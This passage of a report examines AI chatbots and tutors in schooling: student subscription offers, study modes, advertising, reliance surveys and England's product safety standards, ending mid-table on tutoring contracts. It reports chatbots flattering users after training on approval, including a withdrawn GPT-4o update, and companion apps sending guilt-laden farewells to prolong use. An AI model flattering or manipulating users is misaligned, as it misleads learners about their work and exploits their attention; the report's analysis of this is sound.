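A general chatbot such as ChatGPT will teach a student to prove a theorem or write out the proof for her, whichever she asks for. It covers every subject, is free to start using, and doesn't require a school to buy it. Khan Academy counted 2 million Khanmigo users in a school year, while more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Many of them aren't students, but the students among them probably outnumber the users of any tutor built for schoolwork. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, 59% said they used ChatGPT, 23% used Google's Gemini and 3% used Anthropic's Claude.

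### Free years and campus deals

In spring 2025 OpenAI gave American and Canadian college students its $20-a-month Plus plan free until the end of May, which covered their final exams. Google has since made a longer offer. *Google takes on ChatGPT with a free year of Gemini Pro* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that from August 2026 eligible college students in the United States could get a year of Google AI Pro free, while students elsewhere got AI Plus, another paid plan. A year of AI Pro normally costs $200, according to *Google is offering college students a year of its AI Pro plan* (Bonk, 2026). Canadian students have until 31 December to claim a free year, according to *Post-secondary students in Canada can get Gemini free for one year* (MobileSyrup, 2026), so they can still sign up during their December exams.

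Google can recover the cost of a free year even if most students leave when it ends. Suppose a student costs $40 a year to serve, and those who stay pay $200 a year for two more years. Each student who stays then brings in $320 over those two years, after costs, so Google breaks even if one in eight stays. If the plan renews automatically, some of that money will come from people who forgot to cancel, as with other subscriptions.

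Google also gives students reasons to stay that have little to do with learning. Its *Gemini for Students* advertises usage limits four times higher than normal and 5 terabytes of storage. A student who fills that storage has to pay or move her files when the one-year offer ends. By then she may also be used to having Gemini help with every assignment. The chess students' requests for help more than doubled in only 12 weeks.

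OpenAI has recently concentrated on institutions. It is giving graduate students and faculty at two journalism schools more than 400 subscriptions to ChatGPT Edu, its university version, for 2026–27 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI offers 400+ ChatGPT Edu subscriptions to CUNY, Medill journalism programs*). A free version for teachers now reaches school systems in 20 states (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI expands free ChatGPT for Teachers to 55 school systems*). Anthropic also started with universities, launching Claude for Education in April 2025 with Northeastern University, the London School of Economics and Champlain College.

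As with other school licences, the company earns nothing extra when a student uses the chatbot more. But it wants graduates who are used to its product and will buy it themselves or ask their employers for it.

### Study modes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each added a mode that guides students instead of just answering their questions. Anthropic's Learning Mode came first, in April 2025 (BGR, *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*). OpenAI's study mode followed in July and Google's Guided Learning in August.

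OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that study mode ran on written instructions added to an ordinary model, the same method that turned GPT-4 into GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment. The instructions tell the model to ask guiding questions, give hints, break material into small sections and quiz students to check their understanding. OpenAI could revise the instructions quickly in response to feedback, but it accepted that the model would follow them inconsistently. It planned to train the behaviour into its models later. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

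Students usually have to turn study mode on themselves. CSUN, a California State University campus that offers ChatGPT Edu, instructs students to pick it from a menu. On a computer, they can turn it off by pressing Backspace once in the message box.

| Type of account | Study mode in a new chat | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Off | None needed |
| Teenager | Off, but ChatGPT may suggest it | None needed |
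| Teenager with "study hours" | On at the chosen times | Existing chats, custom chatbots (GPTs) and Projects |
| University that requires it | On, with no menu option | Custom chatbots (GPTs) and Projects |

The third row describes part of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users enter it automatically if they give an age in that range or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers or their parents can set study hours, but Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* reports that the setting is off by default. During those hours, a teenager can still return to an earlier chat, and study mode doesn't start automatically there.

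OpenAI's head of youth and families said that ChatGPT's teen version uses nudges instead of making study mode the default (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). When a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, ChatGPT can remind her about study mode and steer her towards it. Nudges are a reasonable choice in some ways, because a teenager who asks when a shop closes doesn't want a guiding question, and making study mode compulsory for homework could send her to another chatbot. But they depend on ChatGPT recognising homework, and a student can disguise an exercise by typing it out without the worksheet's title.

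OpenAI says its early evaluation of tools like study mode found "promising gains in student performance", but the announcement gives no figures. The best independent evidence is indirect. The lightly instructed models in *StudentBench* matched human tutors, so a chatbot in study mode can probably teach well. However, the participants in that study had agreed to an hour of tutoring before a test. Students with homework due the next day may never turn study mode on, just as many ignored Khanmigo.

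ChatGPT's usage limits can also discourage guided study. A student might need eight messages to work through one problem in study mode but only one to ask for the answer. OpenAI applies the same message limits in both cases, so on a limited plan, a student who works through problems runs out of messages sooner. Exempting study mode from the limits would fix this, though OpenAI would have to pay for the extra replies.

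Google's student page offers ready-made prompts for Gemini, including one to have it "walk me step by step through the process to solve this calculus problem" for a homework set. The student may learn from reading the steps, but she can also copy them to finish the homework.

### Offers of further help

Chatbots often end an answer by offering to do more, such as making a summary or setting another problem. Critics see this as a trick to prolong the conversation. But good teachers also often end an explanation by asking the student to try a problem herself, and the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode call for this. Such an offer gives the student practice if she does the next piece of work, as in a quiz, but takes practice away if the chatbot does it for her, as when it offers to write the introduction to her essay.

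Closing messages can prolong use. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbot answered more than a third of them with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something she would miss. In experiments, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The effect on students is probably far smaller, because these apps sell companionship and a polite offer of another practice problem applies much less pressure.

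That study doesn't show why general chatbots end answers with offers. ChatGPT did this before OpenAI sold ads, so advertising can't have been the original reason there. On a flat subscription, each extra reply costs the company money, although it may gain if users find the product more helpful and keep paying. The offers could also come from training, if the people who rate answers prefer those that end with one. The public evidence doesn't establish either a commercial motive or a side effect of training.

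### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. A student who shows a chatbot a weak essay and is told it is excellent has no reason to revise it. Flattery may therefore end her study session early but make her more likely to come back.

There is good evidence that training on user approval causes chatbots to flatter users. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views, and sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A model trained on such judgments learns to flatter even if no one asks it to.

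OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and OpenAI released it. The flattery was a side effect of training, and it reached users because the company gave their approval more weight than the testers' doubts. Duolingo's staff face the same risk when they judge a change by how many people return.

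Flattery may also be profitable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, in which those who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that reduces flattery may therefore lose some users, but OpenAI's withdrawal of the update shows that a company can act against this incentive, at least once the flattery becomes embarrassing. Students may react differently from people discussing personal conflicts, because they will eventually learn from an exam whether the praise was deserved.

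A related worry is that chatbots act too much like people. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, review earlier research and conclude that human-like design makes tutors more engaging but can also distract from learning and encourage emotional attachment. Their own data are comments on YouTube videos, which can't show how often students become attached to a tutor.

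### What the companies promise

OpenAI's advertising principles, published in January 2026, say "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In August 2025, the company had said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent, and that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are close to what Duolingo optimises, and they have the same weakness as a measure of learning. A student may come back because ChatGPT taught her well or because it did her homework and she has more to do.

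OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. With them, ChatGPT is not supposed to encourage emotional dependence, imply that it has feelings or call itself a friend. It also reminds them to take breaks. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these reminders appear more often than for adults and stress that nobody has to reply straight away. Parents can set "quiet hours" when the chatbot is unavailable. These changes could reduce use, which is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't simply maximise it. However, they are aimed at compulsive use and attachment, and a student who copies every answer in ten minutes would never see a break reminder.

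Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can simply provide code when asked, since the person may not want to learn how to write it, but it should respond differently if the person has said she wants to improve her own skills. That distinction is sensible for a tutor, but many students never mention such a goal, and some want to learn the subject but still want to be given tonight's answers.

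### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Logged-in adults see them on the Free plan and on Go, a low-priced subscription, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India*. *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes labelled ads that a separate system selects and that appear below the answer. ChatGPT does not show ads to users under 18 or on university accounts and the more expensive subscriptions.

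*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ChatGPT matches ads to the topic of the current conversation, without using past chats or memories. OpenAI doesn't give advertisers access to conversations, and it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, according to *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026).

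The ad business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October the ads were running in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. But $1 billion a year is only about a dollar for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. If only a fifth of them saw ads, it would be $5 each, compared with $200 for a year of Google's premium plan. For now, turning a free user into a subscriber is worth far more to OpenAI than keeping her in a conversation for longer.

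Homework questions may also be less valuable to advertisers than most, since someone factoring a quadratic usually isn't about to spend money, unlike someone comparing laptops. Language learners are an exception. OpenAI mentions learning a language among the goals people bring to ChatGPT, and an adult practising Spanish there might see an ad for a Spanish course.

A company that sells advertising earns more when students send more messages, and a student can send more when the tutor gives hints than when it gives the answer. In Turkey, pupils sent more messages per problem to the tutor that gave hints. So advertising doesn't necessarily favour giving answers. The company earns as much from eight messages in which a student works out one problem as from eight in which she copies the answers to eight problems.

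When ChatGPT identifies a user as 18 or older, it may move her account out of the teen version and remove that version's protections, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. If she is on the free plan, she can then start seeing ads. For many students, this happens around the time they leave for college, when nobody at home sets their study hours any more.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, arguing that ads would create an incentive to increase the time people spend with it, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so the promise costs it less than it would cost a company with a billion free users.

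### A model of ads and subscriptions

In *Monetizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from October, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) ask what happens when a chatbot company sells both subscriptions and ads. They describe how Google uses the content of AI-written search answers to place ads beside them, and how Meta uses conversations with its AI to target ads in its other apps. When OpenAI launched ads in February, it let free users turn them off in return for fewer daily messages.

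In the model, a single company offers a menu of plans. Each plan has a quality *q*, an advertising intensity *α* between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Users differ in how much they value quality, *θ*, which the company can't observe directly. Each increase in quality costs more than the last. Ads reduce the quality users experience, because people may trust the answers less or hold back personal details that would have improved them. But higher quality makes ads more valuable, since a better chatbot learns more precisely what someone wants.

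Without ads, the company may refuse to serve people who would gladly pay something. A cheap plan for them would tempt richer customers to switch down, so the company would have to lower its premium price. The model captures this with what economists call the virtual value of a user:

*v*(*θ*) = *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*)) / *f*(*θ*)

Here *F*(*θ*) is the share of users who value quality at *θ* or less, and *f*(*θ*) is how densely users cluster at that value. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *v* = 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for users with *θ* below 0.5. The company then offers the bottom half of users nothing. Advertising gives it a second way to earn money from these users, which can make a free plan worthwhile.

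Paying users can lose when a company puts ads in a cheaper plan. Suppose a student values the premium plan at $30 a month and a middle plan at $18, and the middle plan costs $8. The middle plan would leave her $10 better off, so the company can charge at most $20 for premium. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to $14 and its price stays the same, it would leave her only $6 better off, and the company can charge $24 for the same premium plan. The model predicts this pattern when ad-free plans exist alongside plans with some ads. Some users of fully ad-supported plans gain, while everyone on the other plans loses.

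ChatGPT's Go plan, which charges a fee and shows ads, resembles the middle plan in this example. If the comparison holds, advertising helps students who could never have afforded a subscription and leaves those who pay for one worse off.

Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave users better off overall than no limit or a ban, because a ban removes money that pays for the free service. They mention a bill by the American senator Edward Markey that would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. OpenAI already excludes minors from its ads, so the bill would mainly stop it from reversing that policy. In their model, cheaper computing should improve the service and reduce the number of ads, but total advertising revenue can still rise because each remaining ad is worth more.

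The model is less informative about learning. "Quality" in it means whatever users value, which for a student in a hurry may be a finished assignment. The amount of advertising in a plan can vary in the model, but the model doesn't cover whether the company would prolong conversations to show more ads. It also assumes a monopoly, but students who dislike ads in ChatGPT can currently claim a free year of Gemini.

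### Surveys of students' reliance

In the same autumn 2025 survey, Pew found that about 54% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 10% said they did all or most of their schoolwork with such help. The 10% figure is more worrying, although "help" can mean checking finished answers as well as copying them.

The Brookings Institution's January 2026 report on AI in education reaches a stronger conclusion, that the risks to children currently outweigh the benefits. It draws on interviews and focus groups with hundreds of students, parents, teachers and others in 50 countries, along with a review of existing research. Interviews like these are good for finding out what harms people have noticed, but they can't show what share of students depend on AI, because the participants weren't a representative sample and didn't all answer the same survey question.

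Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports that more than 70% of teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship and half use AI companions regularly, according to Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media. The survey counted anyone who had used a companion at least once, and counted a few times a month as regular use, which makes the figures less dramatic. Ortutay also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called "emotional overreliance" a "really common thing" among young people. Altman can see more of ChatGPT's data than outsiders can, but his remark includes no number and isn't about schoolwork.

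According to The Decoder's *AI addiction*, researchers at Sungkyunkwan University and Korea University in South Korea tried to measure AI dependency by surveying 300 students who had used ChatGPT. They defined it as relying on AI too heavily in many parts of life, from coursework to socialising, and depending on it psychologically.

Students who doubted their academic ability reported more academic stress, and stressed students expected more of AI and scored higher on dependency. Self-doubt had no direct link to dependency. The researchers interpret this as low confidence leading to stress, then to higher expectations of AI, and then to dependence. But they surveyed each student only once, so the causation could also run the other way. A student who relies on ChatGPT all term may reach the exams unprepared, become stressed and lose confidence.

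The students also listed harms they associated with AI dependency. Laziness came up 113 times, limited creativity 112 times and less critical thinking 56 times. These are the students' own impressions, and some may have repeated what they heard from teachers or the news. The study also didn't separate acceptable help from cheating.

### What an "AI addiction" scale can show

Researchers usually measure AI addiction by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements and adding up their answers. The total shows how strongly someone feels she relies on AI compared with others who took the same survey. It can help identify students who may want help, or check whether a change to a product makes people feel more or less in control.

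A high score on an AI addiction questionnaire suggests compulsive use if the statements are about failed attempts to cut down. If they are about using AI for most assignments or finding it harder to study without it, a high score may only mean that the student finds AI useful. Most students would also find it harder to study without the internet, and few people would consider all of them addicted.

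A total score also doesn't separate addicts from everyone else. Researchers can choose a cut-off, but to justify it they would need to compare scores with a separate assessment, such as a clinical interview, and they have no agreed diagnosis to base one on. The percentage of students reported as addicted to ChatGPT therefore depends heavily on the cut-off.

These scales are even less suited to measuring dependence on a tutor, because they don't test what students can do without it. A student who asks ChatGPT to quiz her every evening, and whose exam marks are rising, might agree with every statement about relying on it. Another student who copies her algebra from ChatGPT and can no longer solve an equation would score as less dependent if she didn't feel reliant on it.

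Asking students whether AI has harmed their learning doesn't solve this, because they may not notice the harm, as the Turkish pupils didn't. A survey could still help if researchers combined it with a test taken without AI and repeated both a few months later. They could then see whether the students who felt most reliant on AI were the ones whose marks had fallen.

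## England's safety standards and other public rules

OpenAI decides for itself how hard ChatGPT steers teenagers towards study mode, and it can change that at any time. A government can set expectations for every product that schools use, and England's has done so in unusual detail. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards updated on 19 January 2026, covers when a tutor may show a full solution, how it may refer to itself and when it must end a session.

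### Who wrote the standards and whom they bind

The Department for Education began work on the standards in 2024 with a literature review, expert interviews and a ministerial roundtable with technology companies, according to its *Generative AI in Education* (2026). Phillipson's *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit* names Google and Microsoft among the companies the department worked with. The department published a first version in January 2025, then interviewed more experts and organised discussions in schools with over 1,000 pupils. The 2026 update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

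Some of those pupils had asked for a "schools mode" in AI products. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) sees that idea in the new limits on giving answers. Davies, whose organisation, Connected by Data, reported on the discussions, suspects that many tools already in schools don't meet the new expectations. Companies often build these tools on general models that tend to flatter users and give quick answers.

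*AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* (Chantler-Hicks) describes the standards as non-statutory, so no company is legally obliged to follow them. The department wrote them mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges in England, though schools can also use them to compare products. They apply to anything "deployed, marketed, or made accessible" for educational settings, which includes a general chatbot once a school gives it to pupils. Under the standards, a company that builds its tutor on another firm's model must also vouch for that model. That is demanding, since even OpenAI expected its own model to follow the study mode instructions inconsistently.

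### Cognitive development: when a tutor may give the answer

The department expects suppliers to make every effort to prevent "cognitive deskilling". It doesn't define the term, but the idea is close to dependence.

By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with a hint or a partial step and add detail gradually. Before explaining anything, it should ask the pupil to try a first step, describe what she understands, or answer a question about part of the problem. It may show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". In the Turkish experiment, GPT Tutor would have nearly met these clauses and GPT Base would have failed them.

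Some products also have a research or writing mode in which full answers are easier to get. The supplier should make it harder to switch between that mode and the tutoring mode, or require a teacher's approval to switch. ChatGPT's optional study mode would probably fail this standard, because students can easily turn it off.

Suppliers should also build software that detects when pupils are letting it think for them. The signs include clicking a button that reveals the solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an automatic completion of more than a few words, and choosing an option like "complete this for me". Teachers should then receive regular reports of how often pupils asked for this kind of help and how much of it the product gave. The two figures are most useful together, because a pupil who asked for 20 answers may have received two from a guarded tutor or all 20 from an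 unguarded one. The Turkish pupils' high practice marks would have seemed much less impressive alongside such a report.

Under the remaining clauses, a company should regularly consult teachers, psychologists and child-safety experts, train its technical staff in child safety, and have experts monitor how the product affects learners' development. It should publish records of this oversight and a "child-development impact plan" that sets out its design hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates.

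This plan is the closest the standards come to requiring evidence of what pupils can do without the tutor. But the supplier chooses the outcome measures, so it could pick minutes of practice or marks earned with the tutor's help. The department doesn't ask for an unaided test or a comparison with pupils who didn't use the product.

The department also went beyond the evidence in places. Researchers have barely tested delays and caps on help, and the clause on worked examples conflicts with older research. *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) found that students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised solving problems. A beginner may therefore need to see a complete solution before she can make a sensible attempt. The department allows exceptions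 in specific cases, but its only example is reviewing prior knowledge, when the pupil has already met the material.

### Emotional and social development: personality and time limits

This section of the standards aims to prevent emotional dependence, beginning with how suppliers present the product. They should avoid "I think" and similar phrases, as well as names, avatars and characters that suggest a person. They may use a character for a short, clearly framed role-play with a teaching purpose, such as practising a language. Duolingo's video calls might qualify for this exception in a school, but an AI companion that stays with a child through every lesson probably wouldn't.

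A tutor shouldn't try to build a personal relationship with a pupil, invite her to talk about her feelings, or tell her that nobody else will understand. It should remind her that AI can't replace people, for instance by suggesting that she ask a classmate. It may remember what she types only if this supports her learning or the required monitoring.

Other clauses limit how long pupils use a product. The product should suggest breaks and have a default time limit that pupils can't bypass. When a pupil reaches the limit, the session should end and stay closed until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. The product also shouldn't change how it responds when a pupil tries to leave, or keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose. The exception for teaching is necessary because a tutor that gives hints has to ask questions.

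A time limit on each product resembles the one that could remove the incentive for addictive design in Ichihashi and Kim's model. However, the department doesn't say how long the limit should be, so a supplier could comply with the wording by setting it at four hours a day, which would change almost nothing. A short limit could stop a pupil in the middle of evening homework, when no teacher is available to reset it.

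Under England's safety standards, suppliers should report each pupil's session lengths and the "level and nature" of their engagement to teachers. They should also flag signs such as repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session and personal disclosures, and alert the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection, to worrying patterns. The mental health section adds sudden increases in use at night. These signs are a closer measure of compulsive use than total hours. But a teacher with 150 pupils would need two and a half hours a week to spend one minute on each pupil's report, so the reports will help only if they single out the pupils who need attention.

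### Manipulation: flattery, streaks and paid upgrades

The section on manipulation bears most directly on revenue, and it covers products for teachers as well as pupils.

| What suppliers should avoid | A practice it could affect |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Calling a weak essay excellent |
| Deception or unjustified confidence | Presenting a wrong solution as certain |
| Pressure to conform | Telling a pupil that her classmates have finished |
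| Guilt or fear as motivation | A reminder that a character is sad she hasn't practised |
| Threats of loss | A warning that she will lose her streak |
| Rewards tied to status or real-world benefits | Prizes for reaching the top of a league |
| Prolonging use for engagement or revenue | Cliffhangers at the end of a lesson |
| Biased wording or layout that favours paid options | A bright "Upgrade" button beside a faint "No thanks" |
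| Mixing teaching with promotion | An advertisement inside an explanation |
| Dark patterns | A cancellation page that misleads the customer |

Suppliers may still offer rewards such as completion badges, as long as these are transparent, low-stakes and educationally justified. They may also sell upgrades, though the standards restrict how they do so. A company can still reserve its best explanations for paying families, as Mathway does with its step-by-step work.

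The clause against prolonging use would be hard to enforce because it depends on motive. It covers "designing interactions to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue", but good teaching can also make a session longer, as GPT Tutor did in Turkey. In the Chegg case, the FTC could quote managers' messages about cancellation, but an English school that sees a long session has no comparable evidence of the company's motive.

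### An imagined tutor with answers and streaks

The department is working with Oxford University on a collection of invented products that comply with the standards, break them or fall somewhere in between. The university's *Call for Submissions* invited entries in September and October 2026.

Suppose a company sells schools a maths tutor for 12-year-olds. Each exercise has a "Show answer" button that displays the full working. The tutor counts how many days in a row a pupil has practised and resets the count if she misses one. At 8pm it warns her that her 30-day streak is about to end, and it offers her parents protection against missed days for £2 a month.

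| Feature | Likely result | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer on request | Fails | Give hints first, and the answer only after a real attempt |
| No report of answers shown | Fails | Report requests and answers to the teacher |
| No time limit | Fails | Set a limit that only staff can reset |
| Count of days practised | Unclear | Explain its teaching purpose and attach no prizes |
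| Return to zero after a missed day | Probably fails | Keep a running total |
| Warning about losing the streak | Fails | Send a neutral reminder about homework |
| Paid protection for the streak | Probably fails | Remove it |

The company could technically satisfy the answer clauses by unlocking the solution after any wrong entry, but that would leave the same loophole as Khanmigo's redesign. A better version would check whether the entry was at all related to the problem, or ask her to explain one step. The standards don't define a genuine attempt, so an assessor would have to judge how easily pupils could fake one.

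The streak is harder to judge. The company could argue that a streak brings pupils back for short sessions, which do more for memory than one long session a week, without prolonging any of them, and that a number on a screen is no more valuable than a badge. But the department also objects to threatening users with loss if they fail to complete an action, which on a strict reading rules out any streak that resets. The weekly streaks on Khan Academy's redesigned site raise the same question. Ministers seem inclined to be strict. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports that the government is worried about products using "gamification" to increase screen time and is looking at a code of practice.

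Even after all seven changes, the tutor might teach badly. Its hints could be confusing or its exercises too easy, and it would still meet the clauses on answers and streaks.

### Who checks

At present, suppliers mostly judge their own products. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), a British company with an AI platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards. The department had good reason to consult companies, because they know what is practical to build, but a school reading such a table has only the company's word for how the product behaves.

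An independent check might well find problems. The EDDS Institute, which audits education technology, told a parliamentary committee that it had examined ten widely used platforms between September and December 2025. It said most could show policies and documents but not working controls to match, and some couldn't produce a completed data protection assessment or evidence of security testing. The institute has an interest in recommending audits, it didn't name the platforms, and it did the work before the department published the clauses on answers and manipulation. Still, companies that fall short on long-standing legal duties are unlikely to do better on voluntary expectations about hints.

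The government was slow to go further. The 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that ministers rejected amendments to a children's bill that would have set clear standards for classroom technology. In April 2026, a minister said only that the department "continues to encourage industry" to comply and was considering a consultation on certification, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026).

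On 10 November the Department for Education set out its plan for a certification scheme. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the department would run it in-house and may make taking part a legal requirement if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, and companies would have to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Certification would focus on safety, so schools couldn't use it to judge whether pupils learn anything from a product.

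The scheme will not answer the objection about self-certification if the department's assessors only read documents, because that would repeat the weakness that the EDDS Institute found. They could instead pose as pupils, ask an AI tutor for the answers to 50 exercises in the ways children ask, and count how often it provides them. They would need to repeat the test when the supplier changes the underlying model, since the new model may follow the same instructions differently.

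### Chatbots at home

The standards don't cover a pupil's use of ChatGPT on her own phone, even if her school has bought a tutor with safeguards for the same homework. This gap weakens the clauses on giving answers more than those on data or filtering. A school tutor can protect a pupil's data whatever she does elsewhere, but it can't make her attempt a problem if another chatbot will solve it.

Other British laws don't close the gap. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content with each other or that search live websites. It deals with illegal and harmful material, which under the Act doesn't include a correct solution to a quadratic equation. In June 2026 a minister said that the government would bring unregulated chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's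 *Summary of evidence document* (2026) describes a wider consultation on age limits for chatbots and restrictions on addictive design. Those measures could reduce late-night use but wouldn't stop a student from copying an assignment.

A law that required every chatbot to withhold homework answers would be very hard to apply. The same question might come from a pupil, a parent checking the pupil's work or an engineer, and the company would have to guess who was asking.

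### Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes some education software as high-risk, such as systems that decide admissions, detect cheating in tests or evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. A tutor that tests pupils and then chooses their next lesson probably qualifies, while a chatbot that only explains a page may not. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but they don't have to withhold answers. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025. It covers techniques that deceive people or exploit their age, but only when these distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, so it would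 rarely cover a warning about a lost streak.

A planned EU consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, may address engagement more directly. The European Commission wants it to tackle dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are difficult to cancel. Unlike the English standards, it could cover apps that families buy themselves. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some years.

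American states have mainly targeted social media and companion chatbots. New York and California passed laws in 2024 restricting "addictive feeds" for children. Both define a feed as a personalised stream of material that users create or share, so they do not cover a tutor that picks a pupil's next exercise. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules, which were still proposals in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law.

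The companion laws are less clear about tutors. California's, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law exempts several kinds of business software but doesn't mention tutors, so it probably doesn't cover a tutor that sticks to algebra but might cover one that chats and remembers a child's friends. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship and exempts those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Neither law restricts chatbots from giving students homework answers.

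At the federal level, CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Tutoring doesn't appear to be the focus of the investigation, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in any industry, as it did in its order against Chegg over subscriptions. If a company promised not to optimise for time spent and then did so, the agency could have a case based on that promise.

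### School bans and what they remove

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts adopted simpler rules. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. Teachers can enforce a ban without judging whether a pupil made a genuine attempt or whether a streak is manipulative.

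A minister said in November that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026), yet the government plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils. The two policies are compatible only if the minister was thinking of general chatbots. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that human tutors want the Department for Education to consult them first because they fear the tools will lack human oversight. The tutors could lose work to these tools, but their worry is reasonable because some pupils made little use of AI tutors when left alone with them.

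The case for a ban is stronger while the benefits remain as modest as they were in the Tennessee trial. A district that waits a year for better evidence may not lose much, and it avoids buying a product like GPT Base by mistake.

However, a school ban removes AI tutors with safeguards from the place where adults can supervise their use, and leaves general chatbots available at home. It will barely affect families who can afford a human tutor, as many wealthier families in China kept theirs after the 2021 restrictions on private tutoring. New York's ban also covers only younger pupils, although the ALEKS data suggest that older ones take AI shortcuts most. The city may have other reasons to protect young children, including concerns about emotional attachment and screen time.

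A district could instead block general chatbots on school devices and allow only tutors that have passed an independent test of how they respond when students ask for answers. This would preserve some useful tutoring, but it would require the kind of testing that England has only begun to plan.

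## Paying suppliers for measured learning

England's standards restrict how a tutor behaves, but a company that meets them earns the same whether or not pupils learn. Under an outcomes-based contract, a school district pays the supplier partly or wholly according to pupils' results, so the two share the risk that a product fails. The Texas Education Agency points out that the district carries that risk alone under a fixed-price contract.

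American districts had completed five outcomes-based contracts by 2022 and 46 by 2025, according to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026). The Center is a non-profit that promotes these contracts and helps districts write them. Michigan now requires schools to use them to get money from a $50 million fund for online tutoring. In October 2026 four California districts joined a statewide group that will buy tutoring this way, according to the Center's *4 California School Districts Join Statewide Cohort to Advance Outcomes Based Contracts* (2026).

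### What Duval County paid for

In Duval County, the Florida school district that covers Jacksonville, about 5,000 pupils a year started high school in a pre-algebra course because they had fallen behind. The district hired FEV Tutor, which supplied human tutors online, to give struggling eighth-graders three half-hour mathematics sessions a week. FutureEd's *Outcomes-based Tutoring Contracts Get Results, Save Money* lists the fees.

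| What the pupil achieved | Added fee | Total for that pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Received tutoring | $800 | $800 |
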